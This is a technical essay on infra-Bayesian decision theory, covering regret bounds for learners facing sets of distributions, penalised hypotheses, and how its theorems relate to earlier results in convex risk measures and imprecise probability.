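| What the learner estimates | The distribution | The constraints that define the set | Which arm has paid best |
| Benchmark | Highest risk-adjusted value of an arm | Highest guaranteed expected reward | Best single arm in hindsight |
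| What counts as performance | Risk-adjusted value of the chosen arms | Reward received | Reward received |

The same set of distributions can appear in either of the first two columns. For the mean of the worst half, the distributions that at most double the reference probabilities are used only to calculate a value. But an opponent actually chooses from such a set in research on smoothed adversaries, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) compares with its own setting. The learner in that research knows the set, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner has to discover it.

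Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the person refilling the urn always makes half of the balls black. Then "a third are red" and "a third are red and half are black" are both true. Under the second hypothesis, the bet that pays 1.5 on black guarantees 0.75, which is more than 2/3. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis provides. The learner therefore benefits from any regularity that one of its hypotheses describes, even if the rest of the environment is unpredictable.

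With only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve this, because the best arm in hindsight does at least as well as the arm with the best guarantee. The new theory is for problems with too many arms to try separately. Kosoy's example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a constant expected number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. Waiting times need not vary smoothly with the settings, because drivers may abruptly change their route when a light's duration passes some threshold, but the city can still learn the expected total number of trips.

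### Learning equations

Kosoy's algorithm, called IUCB, maintains a set of hypotheses that it has not ruled out. It works in cycles:

1. Select the remaining hypothesis with the highest guarantee V, and find the arm that achieves it.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard every hypothesis whose constraints the average violates by more than a margin for sampling error.

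If the outcomes fit the selected hypothesis, the learner earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. Otherwise, the learner can discard the selected hypothesis. The learner can follow a false hypothesis forever without regret, provided nature keeps behaving as if it were true.

The regret bound grows with √n, up to logarithmic factors, and with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. It does not depend on the number of arms. When the hypotheses have a positive gap, regret grows only with the logarithm of n. In the simplest such case, an optimal arm's lowest possible reward exceeds every other arm's highest possible reward by a fixed amount. For a repeated zero-sum game with an unknown payoff matrix, the logarithmic bound improves on earlier √n bounds, but its constants are very large, including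 a factor of about 200 billion when each player has ten moves.

These results require each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "the expected numbers of beach and cinema trips add up to 0.8". Hypotheses that use inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one of Kosoy's lower bounds, the outcome is essentially a point in a D-dimensional ball, an arm is a direction, and the reward is how far the outcome lies from the centre in that direction. In the limiting case, the hypothesis only rules out average outcomes in a cap on one side of the ball. The best arm points directly away from the cap and guarantees −1/2, while most arms guarantee only −1.

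The learner does not know where the cap is, and nature can avoid revealing it. Whenever an arm misses the best direction by more than a small angle ε, nature can return an outcome that depends only on the arm and gives a reward about ε²/4 below −1/2. The learner then discovers only that this arm is wrong, and the number of directions it may have to try grows like 1/ε^(D−1). Regret grows at least like n^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is √n for D = 5 and n^0.9 for D = 21. Even a simple statement like "this arm's average reward is at least 0.6" is an inequality, and Kosoy reports that such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds when the reward is the only feedback.

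### Estimating with a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy treat arbitrary closed convex sets and ask which classes of hypotheses a learner can handle. Their answer depends on what they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner must accept under hypotheses it cannot tell apart using its current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks like a power of the estimation error, and good enough estimates are available, regret grows at most like n raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. When the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the error, for example, they are about n^(3/4) and n^(1/2), respectively.

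Their algorithm, E2D, starts each round by predicting the outcome distribution for every action. It then randomises over actions to minimise the worst shortfall from the hypotheses' guarantees. It discounts a hypothesis's shortfall if, for the actions the learner is likely to choose, the prediction lies far from the distributions the hypothesis allows, because the outcome will then help to test that hypothesis.

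The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds lie far from its set, its bettor makes money on average. No bettor can ever own more than the total, so these errors must stop accumulating. With 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1 percent, the sum of squared errors relative to the true hypothesis never exceeds 12.2, however many rounds there are. (The error is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

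It is not enough for the market's predictions to be close to the true hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. This prediction is too high, but the hypothesis allows it, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

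For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. However, the algorithm may be impractically slow.

### Environments with states

Most earlier research on robust decision processes lets the agent learn from a reference model at the centre of each set of transition distributions before facing the rest of the set. Here the agent has no such training period, and nature can choose any distribution in each set starting in the first episode.

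*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already proved a bound for an equivalent problem. The learner plays a game with states against an opponent and observes only its own rewards and the next states, not the opponent's actions. Kosoy interprets the result as a bound for robust decision processes, because the opponent's hidden move can stand for nature's choice of a distribution after each of the learner's actions.

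Tian and colleagues also show why the learner should compete with the guaranteed value. In their counterexample, the learner makes T binary choices in each episode and receives the high reward only if all of them are right. The opponent randomly relabels the states in each episode, so the learner can't infer the right choices from the transitions. A learner competing with the best policy in hindsight effectively has 2^T sequences of choices to try. With 20 steps, it would need on the order of a million episodes before its average regret could fall. The guaranteed value is a fairer target here, because no learner can guarantee the high reward when the opponent can change which choices are right.

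Their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's guaranteed value and uses a rule from adversarial bandits to choose actions in that state. It does not estimate transition probabilities, because it could not learn them without seeing the opponent's moves. Regret over K episodes grows like K^(2/3) and does not depend on how many moves the opponent has, so the number of distributions in a set does not affect it.

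With S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a bound of order T√(S³AK). It grows more slowly with the number of episodes K than the older algorithm's bound, but faster with the number of states. On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is smaller only when K exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. The older algorithm is also computationally efficient, while Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √K growth.

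### A penalty inside the algorithm

Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for linear problems without states, when the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. The first version scores each arm by its worst reward inside the ellipsoid and plays the highest-scoring arm for a fixed number of rounds before choosing again. Its regret grows like n^(2/3).

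To improve this to √n, they replace the hard boundary with a penalty. The new score of an arm is

min over y of { r(x, y) + λ q(x, y) },

where y ranges over all average outcomes, q is the squared distance from the centre of the ellipsoid, measured relative to its size in each direction, and λ is about √n. Outcomes in unexplored directions carry a large penalty, which makes the arms that could lead to them look attractive. As the ellipsoid grows, the penalty falls. The learner can also use the penalty on the average outcome so far to decide when to stop playing an arm, instead of waiting for a fixed number of rounds.

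This score has the form of a variational preference, although every hypothesis is still crisp. The penalty reflects what the learner has not yet explored and is not part of any hypothesis. Language models helped draft the appendix proofs, and the paper credits one of them, GPT-6 Astra, with improving the bound to √n. The result should therefore be checked independently.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, small changes to the problem make efficient learning impossible. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, which naturally describes probabilities over finitely many outcomes such as colours. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is not.

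### Charging the penalty once or every round

The bounds in these four papers all concern crisp hypotheses, so none of them covers a hypothesis that assigns positive, finite penalties to distributions. The rest of the argument is original reasoning from the definitions, except where a source is cited.

With a penalty, one has to decide how often to apply it. Suppose the payoff f in each of n rounds is 1 for tails and 0 for heads, and the penalty is relative entropy with respect to a fair coin, with θ = 1. If a single toss determines the payoff in all n rounds, nature chooses the coin's bias once and the penalty is applied once, so the value per round is h(nf)/n. If there is a new toss in each round and the penalty for its bias is applied every time, the value per round stays at h(f).

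| Rounds n | Value per round, one penalty | Value per round, penalty every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3799 | 0.3799 |
| 2 | 0.2831 | 0.3799 |
| 10 | 0.0693 | 0.3799 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.3799 |

The middle column tends to zero because

h(nf)/n = min over p of { E_p[f] + α(p)/n }.

Any finite penalty becomes negligible when n is large. What remains is the crisp worst case over the domain of α, and for this coin the domain contains every bias. (Discounting slows the decline by limiting the total stake. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no end date, the value is 0.035 per round.)

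A one-off penalty therefore adds little to learning theory. If the worst distribution in the domain has a penalty of k, the penalised benchmark for n rounds exceeds the crisp one by at most k in total, so a learner's regret bound for the crisp hypothesis rises by at most k. In the example k is 0.693, while √n is 1,000 after a million rounds. But the crisp hypothesis may be useless, as it is in the example, where it permits anything.

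### The guarantee from a repeated penalty

If nature pays in every round, the penalty keeps its effect. Let α_x(p) be the penalty on distribution p at arm x, and redefine the arm's guarantee as

v(x) = min over p of { E_p[r(x, ·)] + α_x(p) }.

If nature uses pₜ in round t and the learner plays xₜ, the expected reward in that round is at least v(xₜ) − α_{xₜ}(pₜ). Now let V be the highest v(x), and define regret as the largest value, over nature's choices, of nV minus the expected sum of rewards and penalties. Rearranging gives

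expected total reward ≥ nV − expected total penalty − regret.

For crisp hypotheses the penalty is zero whenever nature keeps to the allowed set, so this is the earlier definition. For the coin, with a new toss each round and only one arm, there is no regret, and 10,000 rounds give:

| Probability of tails | Total penalty | Guaranteed total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every round | 0 | 3,799 | 5,000 |
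| 0.1 in 1,000 rounds, otherwise 0.5 | 368 | 3,431 | 4,600 |
| 0.2689 in every round | 1,109 | 2,689 | 2,689 |
| 0 in every round | 6,931 | −3,133 | 0 |

With finitely many arms, a learner can get a similar guarantee from an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm. Its total reward falls short of what the arm with the highest v(x) would have earned by at most a regret term of order √n. That arm would have earned at least nV minus the penalties on the distributions nature chose for it. This holds for every hypothesis at once, and the learner does not need to know any of the penalties.

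No such shortcut is available with infinitely many arms, and the algorithms for crisp hypotheses may fail. IUCB permanently discards a hypothesis that the data contradict. If the person refilling the urn makes half the balls red for long enough, the learner can discard "a third are red" and be left with no suitable hypothesis when the share returns to a third. E2D also excludes a hypothesis once its accumulated distance from the predictions passes a limit. A learner for non-crisp hypotheses would have to tolerate departures in proportion to their penalties.

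### Penalties as corruption

A guarantee of the same form holds for bandits with adversarial corruption, which Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme introduced in 2018. An adversary can alter some of the rewards drawn from fixed distributions, and the regret bound grows with the total amount of alteration.

The connection is exact when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty on p is its total variation distance from a reference P, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and P give to any event. Moving from P to p can lower an expected reward by at most this distance. The penalised value is therefore the ordinary expectation under P, and the guarantee is the usual benchmark minus the total corruption.

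Every crisp hypothesis already contains a penalty of this kind when payoffs are limited to that range. The smallest penalty that represents it is the total variation distance from p to the nearest allowed distribution. Under "a third are red", the penalty is the difference between the actual share of red balls and 1/3. If the share is 0.4 in 500 of 10,000 rounds, the total penalty is 33, and the guarantee for always betting on "black or yellow" falls from 6,667 to 6,633.

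A crisp hypothesis could instead allow for the error by permitting any share up to 0.4. Its guarantee would then be 6,000, because it would have to allow for a departure in every round. Appel and Kosoy object similarly that existing regret bounds with a term for model error typically require the model to be accurate everywhere. A repeated penalty counts only departures at the arms the learner plays.

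### Can outcomes reveal a penalty?

Suppose two entropic hypotheses have a fair coin as the reference, the first with θ = 1 and the second with θ = 2. The bet on tails is worth 0.3799 under the first and 0.2831 under the second, so it is better than a sure 0.33 only under the first. Both hypotheses give every bias a finite penalty, so they allow nature the same choices. Any sequence of tosses that is possible under one is therefore possible under the other, and the data cannot refute either.

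Data can refute only a claim about the domain. Outcomes outside the domain count against a hypothesis, but the hypothesis is not refuted if nature never uses some of the distributions inside it. Kosoy and Pathak make this point about crisp sets and add that it does no harm, because the learner does not need to know about options nature never takes.

The learner also cannot observe how much penalty nature has paid. A fair coin incurs no penalty. If nature instead follows a fixed list of heads and tails, it uses a probability of 0 or 1 each time and pays 0.693 per round, yet the list may look exactly like a sequence of fair tosses. For a single arm, a better guarantee avoids this problem. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so the total depends only on the average distribution p̄, and

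expected total reward ≥ n(h(f) − α(p̄)).

Because α is convex, nα(p̄) is at most the sum of the separate penalties. If half of the 10,000 entries on the list are tails, the guarantee rises from −3,133 to 3,799, and the learner can estimate p̄ from the outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use the same step when they apply their penalty to the average outcome of a run of rounds.

An opponent that really paid the penalty would reveal it. With relative entropy, an opponent minimising reward plus penalty chooses a probability p of tails for which

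θ = ln((1 − p)/p) / stake.

If tails comes up about 12 percent of the time when the stake is 1, then θ is about 2. This inference depends on knowing that the opponent minimises that sum. Kosoy treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the environment that are hard to model, such as drivers choosing between the beach and the cinema. We have no reason to expect the drivers' choices to follow the formula, so the designer still has to supply θ.

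## Checking whether an infra-Bayesian theorem was already known

Appel and Kosoy called the first three theorems of their 2020 account elementary and expected that someone had already proved them, in greater generality, in convex analysis. They learned of imprecise probability (the study of sets of distributions) and of Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations only after reaching similar ideas themselves. The innovations they claimed were attaching extra data to the distributions so that updating is dynamically consistent, and connecting the resulting theory with reinforcement learning. Kosoy later wrote that the update rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993, and that the main novelty is the connection with learning theory.

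Their guess about the first three theorems, which concern the first version of the theory, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and signed measures, is safe. The first theorem describes the continuous linear functions that are nonnegative on every allowed pair (m, b). Any such function has the form m(f) + cb. Applying it to the pair (0, 1) gives c ≥ 0, applying it to a unit mass at x with constant 0 gives f(x) ≥ 0, and applying it to a negative unit mass at x with constant 1 gives f(x) ≤ c. The function is therefore c(m(g) + b), which is c times the value of some payoff g between 0 and 1. The second theorem is that every pair in a closed set has a minimal pair below it, and the proof uses Zorn's lemma. The third is that closed convex sets with different minimal pairs assign different values to some payoff, and the proof uses a separating hyperplane.

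In a sequel, Appel and Kosoy wrote that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to have gone beyond crisp sets, but some of it had. Their claim that consistent updating requires going beyond crisp sets is largely correct.

### How to compare two theorems

A reader who wants to know whether an infra-Bayesian theorem has an earlier version can proceed as follows:

1. Restate the theorem in terms of h or its penalty, with all signs in one convention.
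2. Write down which payoffs, state spaces and values of λ and b it allows, and what continuity it assumes.
3. Look for the statement under the names that other fields use, and among the papers that cite their standard books.
4. Check whether one theorem's hypotheses include the other's.

If the hypotheses and conclusions of the infra-Bayesian theorem match those of an earlier one, they are the same theorem. The infra-Bayesian theorem is a special case if the earlier one covers more, and an extension if the earlier one covers less. Otherwise, we have found no counterpart, though one may still exist.

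The duality between functionals and sets of pairs shows why the second step matters. Apart from the continuity conditions, the λ = 1 case is the representation theorem that Föllmer and Schied, and independently Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, published in 2002. That theorem also gives the equivalence between cash additivity and λ = 1. By 2015, Cheridito and colleagues had a representation without cash additivity, under weaker conditions. Appel and Kosoy add an exact match between their continuity conditions and a relatively compact set of measures. They later reported a subtle flaw in their treatment of Polish spaces, where they had put the wrong topology on the bounded continuous functions. They have since fixed it, so the corrected version is the one to rely on.

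The overlap with Peng's theory goes beyond the duality. He defines a nonlinear expectation as a monotone functional that leaves constants unchanged. If it is concave, it is also cash additive, by the test on sure payoffs. His sublinear expectations are the crisp functionals with the sign reversed. Peng calls Y independent of X if one can value a payoff that depends on both by applying the functional with X held fixed, then applying it again to the result. Appel and Kosoy's direct product, which is recursive composition with the same later functional after every x, has this form.

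The order matters in both theories. Suppose one coin is fair, the other has a probability of tails between 0.3 and 0.7, and a bet pays 1 if the two tosses match. If the fair coin is tossed second, the bet's worst-case expected payoff is 0.5. If it is tossed first, the other coin's bias can depend on the result, and the worst case is 0.3.

### Convex lower previsions

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which Appel and Kosoy recommend, is about lower previsions, which are the highest prices at which someone would buy uncertain payoffs. Walley calls a set of these prices coherent if no opponent can guarantee a gain by combining purchases at those prices, in any nonnegative amounts, with a bet against one of the payoffs. Coherent lower previsions are the crisp functionals.

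*Convex imprecise previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2003) weakened this requirement within Walley's framework by making the opponent's purchases add up to the same total stake as the bet against. *Uncertainty Modelling and Conditioning with Convex Imprecise Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2005) gives the resulting axioms. On a linear space of payoffs that contains the constants, prices meet this weaker requirement exactly when they are monotone, concave and cash additive. A convex lower prevision is called centered if the zero payoff also has price zero. Apart from Appel and Kosoy's continuity conditions, the centered convex lower previsions are the cash-additive infradistributions.

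Pelessoni and Vicig also represent such a prevision as the minimum of expected payoff plus a penalty, and they collect the pairs (Q, r) for which Q(f) + r is at least the price of f for every f. For centered previsions, these are the infra-Bayesian pairs with λ = 1. So work on imprecise probability, like work on convex risk measures and variational preferences, had already gone beyond crisp sets, 15 years before Appel and Kosoy's account in the case of imprecise probability.

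In one respect the earlier theory is more general, because it applies to any collection of payoffs, even a handful. From the prices of these payoffs, Pelessoni and Vicig construct the convex natural extension, the lowest monotone, concave and cash-additive functional that never falls below the given prices. It can be used to correct inconsistent prices. For example, no convex risk measure agrees with the regulator who allowed withdrawals of 6, 6 and 0 against two opposite positions and an empty account. The convex natural extension of those decisions assigns 1 to the empty account. Subtracting 1 from all its values gives withdrawals of 5, 5 and 0, which are the expected payoffs if boom and recession are equally likely.

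The same construction already gives the infra-Bayesian supremum for cash-additive functionals. If each payoff's given price is the higher of two advisers' values, the convex natural extension is the supremum of their functionals, and its value at zero shows whether the advisers are compatible. Appel and Kosoy's existence test therefore has an earlier version in this case, and they add the case where λ differs from 1.

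Pelessoni and Vicig's 2005 work also covers conditional previsions, but it uses Walley's generalised Bayes rule. Under this rule, the value of f given E is the number x for which a bet paying f − x on E and nothing elsewhere is worth zero. By cash additivity, this is the condition Li used in 2022 to characterise updating each prior separately. So Pelessoni and Vicig went beyond crisp sets but kept a rule that can make an agent abandon its plan. This is why the second half of Appel and Kosoy's statement still holds, although economists have also avoided such reversals by restricting the set of priors or by letting the rule depend on the plan.

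### Testing the claim about the update rule

Kosoy's comparison with Gilboa and Schmeidler is about rankings. Given a fixed payoff g outside the event E, the agent ranks f above f′ after E exactly when it ranked f★g above f′★g before, where f★g pays f on E and g outside it. This definition makes sense for any ranking, so it does not require a crisp functional.

The penalised urn provides a test. If the bet pays r on red, x on black and y on yellow, and x and y differ by at most 2, its value is

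h = (r + x + y)/3 − (x − y)²/12.

Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The infra-Bayesian rule gives:

| Payoff on yellow | Bet on red, in advance | Bet on black, in advance | Bet on red, updated | Bet on black, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.556 |

The updated ranking always agrees with the advance ranking, as Kosoy's claim implies. This holds for every infradistribution if the divisor S is positive, by the identity behind dynamic consistency.

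The equivalence does not cover Appel and Kosoy's theorem that updating an infradistribution always gives another infradistribution. That theorem lies outside the setting of Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derive their update rules for non-additive probabilities and for sets of priors. Neither model can represent the agent in the example after the observation. When yellow pays 0, the updated functional is (4r + 4x − x²)/7, whose indifference curves bend. On two states, a non-additive probability or a set of priors gives indifference curves that are straight on either side of r = x.

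A ranking of payoffs also doesn't determine the new weights of a learner's hypotheses. Each weight depends on the hypothesis's S, and two functionals that rank all payoffs identically can have different values of S. Kosoy's statement is right about choices under a single functional, crisp or not, but combining hypotheses also requires the normalised functional.

### The distance between two infradistributions

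Appel and Kosoy define the distance between two infradistributions as

d(h, h′) = sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, ‖f‖),

where f ranges over bounded Lipschitz payoffs and ‖f‖ is the larger of its greatest absolute value and its Lipschitz constant. They prove that this agrees, up to a constant factor, with the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of pairs, which is the furthest that any pair in one set lies from the other set. To measure the distance between two measures, they use the largest difference between their integrals of any f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1.

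This theorem restates, in new notation, one that Lars Hörmander proved in the 1950s. He showed that the Hausdorff distance between closed convex sets equals the largest difference between their support functions over directions of length at most 1. The sets here contain pairs (m, b) of a measure and a constant. A direction consists of a payoff f and a number t, and for positive t the lowest value of m(f) + tb over the set is t·h(f/t). If the distance between two pairs is the distance between their measures plus the difference between their constants, a direction has length max(‖f‖, t). For a given F = f/t, the largest t allowed is then 1/max(1, ‖F‖), and Hörmander's formula becomes exactly Appel and Kosoy's. With this choice, the two distances are equal. The sets are unbounded only towards larger constants, which does not affect the argument.

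The distance has a drawback for anyone using penalties. For a fair coin whose sides are a distance of 1 apart, the entropic functional with θ = 0.01 differs from the plain expectation by only 0.00125 on a payoff of 0 or 1. On a payoff of 0 or 10,000, the difference is 4,931, or 0.493 after dividing by the size of the payoff. The distance between the two functionals is 0.5 for every positive θ, so the entropic functional does not converge to the expectation in this distance as θ tends to zero, even though its value for each payoff converges to that payoff's expectation.

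Convex analysts had a remedy before infra-Bayesianism existed. Hedy Attouch and Roger Wets studied a form of convergence that compares convex functions only on bounded regions, and Gerald Beer proved in 1990 that conjugation preserves it in both directions on normed spaces. Under this convergence, the entropic functionals do approach the expectation. Appel and Kosoy later replaced their distance with topologies they considered more suitable, though they still regarded its theorems as correct.

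### Infinitely many stages

Appel and Kosoy value a payoff that depends on an infinite sequence by composing the first n stages, filling in the remaining outcomes with worst cases from arbitrary compact sets, and letting n grow. They prove that if every stage after the first is cash additive, the limit exists and does not depend on the compact sets.

For example, suppose each toss of a coin has a probability of tails between 0.3 and 0.7, and tails on toss t pays 2⁻ᵗ. If we stop after five tosses, the worst-case expected payoff is 0.2906 when we treat all later tosses as heads and 0.3219 when we treat them all as tails. Both values tend to 0.3 as we include more tosses before stopping.

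In 2018, Robert Denk, Michael Kupper and Max Nendel published an extension of Kolmogorov's theorem to convex expectations that preserve constants. Kolmogorov's theorem builds a probability distribution on infinite sequences from consistent distributions on finite ones. Cash-additive stages meet the extension's consistency requirement, because adding a later stage doesn't change the value of an earlier payoff. So the existence of the infinite composition is a special case of the 2018 theorem when that theorem's continuity condition holds. Appel and Kosoy also show that the infinite composition varies continuously with the starting state, which doesn't follow from existence alone.

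### The infra-disintegration theorem

In ordinary probability, the disintegration theorem splits any joint distribution of x and y into a distribution of x and a conditional distribution of y for each x. An infradistribution generally does not split this way. Appel and Kosoy prove instead that a two-stage functional remains two-stage after an update.

Let h₀ value payoffs that depend on x, and let hₓ value what remains after x. The observation has likelihood L(x, y), and g(x, y) is the payoff if the agent does not see it. As before, f★g means Lf + (1 − L)g. For each x, define

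z(x) = hₓ(0★g) and S(x) = hₓ(1★g) − hₓ(0★g).

The updated later functional h′ₓ is hₓ updated on its own part of L and g. The updated first-stage functional is

h′₀(v) = [h₀(z + Sv) − h₀(z)] / [h₀(z + S) − h₀(z)].

The theorem states that composing h′₀ with the h′ₓ gives the same functional as updating the original composition.

The proof is short. The identity for dynamic consistency gives hₓ(f★g) = z(x) + S(x)h′ₓ(f). Applying h₀ to both sides gives the advance value of f★g under the whole composition. That value is h₀(z) when f = 0 and h₀(z + S) when f = 1. The ordinary update subtracts h₀(z) from the advance value and divides by h₀(z + S) − h₀(z), which gives the formula for h′₀.

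The theorem tells an agent how to update when it is unsure of its prior over hypotheses. In the earlier mixture of two hypotheses, suppose the weight of the first, the pair of priors p₁ and p₂, can now be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and C pays 1. After the agent learns that C has not occurred:

| Hypothesis | z | S | Updated value of the bet on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

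In the worst case, the first hypothesis has weight 0.6, so h₀(z) = 0.39. The value of z + S is 1 under both hypotheses, and the advance value of the bet is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74. The updated value is (0.74 − 0.39)/0.61 = 0.574.

The prior weight of 0.6 becomes masses of 0.738 and 0.262 on the two hypotheses, with no constant. The prior weight of 0.4 becomes masses of 0.492 and 0.393, with a constant of 0.115, so the range of prior weights does not become a range of posterior weights. An agent that starts with a crisp set of priors over hypotheses therefore needs pairs with λ below 1 after a single observation.

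The theorem's later functionals exist only where S(x) is positive, and their Lipschitz constants can grow without bound as S(x) tends to zero. If each functional is an ordinary expectation, S(x) is the likelihood of the observation given x, and the theorem reduces to Bayes' rule. No version with both a payoff g and a general h₀ has turned up in the economic or financial literature.

A later infra-Bayesian result has a partial precedent. It describes, for any crisp functional, the smallest set of distributions that contains the functional's own set and splits into two stages. On a finite tree, this is the smallest set containing the original that is rectangular in the sense Epstein and Schneider introduced in 2003. Extending this to continuous spaces takes further work, because conditional distributions there are defined only up to events of probability zero.

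### Fuzzy events

The fuzzy update, the rule for observations that are only more or less likely, is a case of the same theorem in which the second stage records whether the agent saw the observation. Then S(x) = L(x) and z(x) = (1 − L(x))g(x), and the formula for h′₀ becomes the fuzzy update. Treating a signal as part of the state is standard in Bayesian statistics and information economics, so the fuzzy update is best seen as an application of the rule for ordinary events.

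The theorem also covers unknown likelihoods. In the earlier alarm example, suppose we know only that the probability of the alarm sounding in B is between 0.4 and 0.6. With g = 1, the worst case for payoffs of at most 1 uses the highest likelihood, 0.6. The bet on A is worth 0.82 in advance and a payoff of 0 after the alarm is worth 0.35, so the updated value is (0.82 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.723. The updated value was 0.76 when the likelihood was known to be 0.5.

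### The verdicts

| Infra-Bayesian result | Nearest earlier work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Duality for λ = 1 | Föllmer and Schied, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002) | Same theorem, apart from continuity conditions |
| Duality for any λ | Cheridito and colleagues (2015) | Special case, with a sharper statement about compactness |
| Cash additivity means λ = 1 | Föllmer and Schied (2002) | Same theorem |
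| Pairs (m, b) | Pelessoni and Vicig (2005) for λ = 1 | Extension |
| Supremum | Pelessoni and Vicig (2005) for λ = 1 | Extension |
| Update, as a ranking | Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) | Same rule |
| Updating always stays within the class | None | No counterpart found |
| Distance between functionals and between sets | Hörmander (1950s) | Same theorem |
| Existence of infinite compositions | Denk, Kupper and Nendel (2018) | Special case under their continuity condition |
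| Infra-disintegration | Bayes' rule | Extension; no general counterpart found |
| Regret bounds for sets of transition distributions | Tian and colleagues (2020) | Different bound for an equivalent problem |
| Regret bounds for general classes of crisp hypotheses | None | No counterpart found |

### How much a failed search proves

Most of these results are related to earlier ones, so if no earlier result has been found for a theorem, it may be because nobody has searched under the right name. Suppose 60 percent of such theorems have an earlier version, and a search finds 70 percent of those versions. After a failed search, the chance that an earlier version exists is still 0.18/0.58, or about 31 percent.

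Someone searching for concave functionals could easily overlook the convex lower previsions. These functionals are concave, but "convex" refers to the stakes, which add up to 1. The names also changed between papers. In Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*, the larger class is called "weakly convex" and the centered class is called "convex". Following citations of Walley's book would lead to both classes.

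Failing to find an earlier result is stronger evidence of novelty in learning theory, because the problem is easier to recognise there. A paper that proves a regret bound against an unknown set of distributions will probably use words such as "robust", "adversarial" or "zero-sum". Searching for "zero-sum" leads to the work of Tian and colleagues, whose bound Kosoy herself identified as relevant. Nothing comparable has appeared under any of these names for the general hypothesis classes in Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work, which supports Kosoy's view that the main novelty lies there.

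The evidence that the result is new is weaker for infra-disintegration and for the theorem that updating stays within the class, since both have short proofs and could appear in earlier papers as unnamed lemmas. The literature on cash-subadditive risk measures is a good place to look next. It already combines penalties with measures of mass below 1, so someone working on it who wanted a dynamically consistent update would have had most of the tools.
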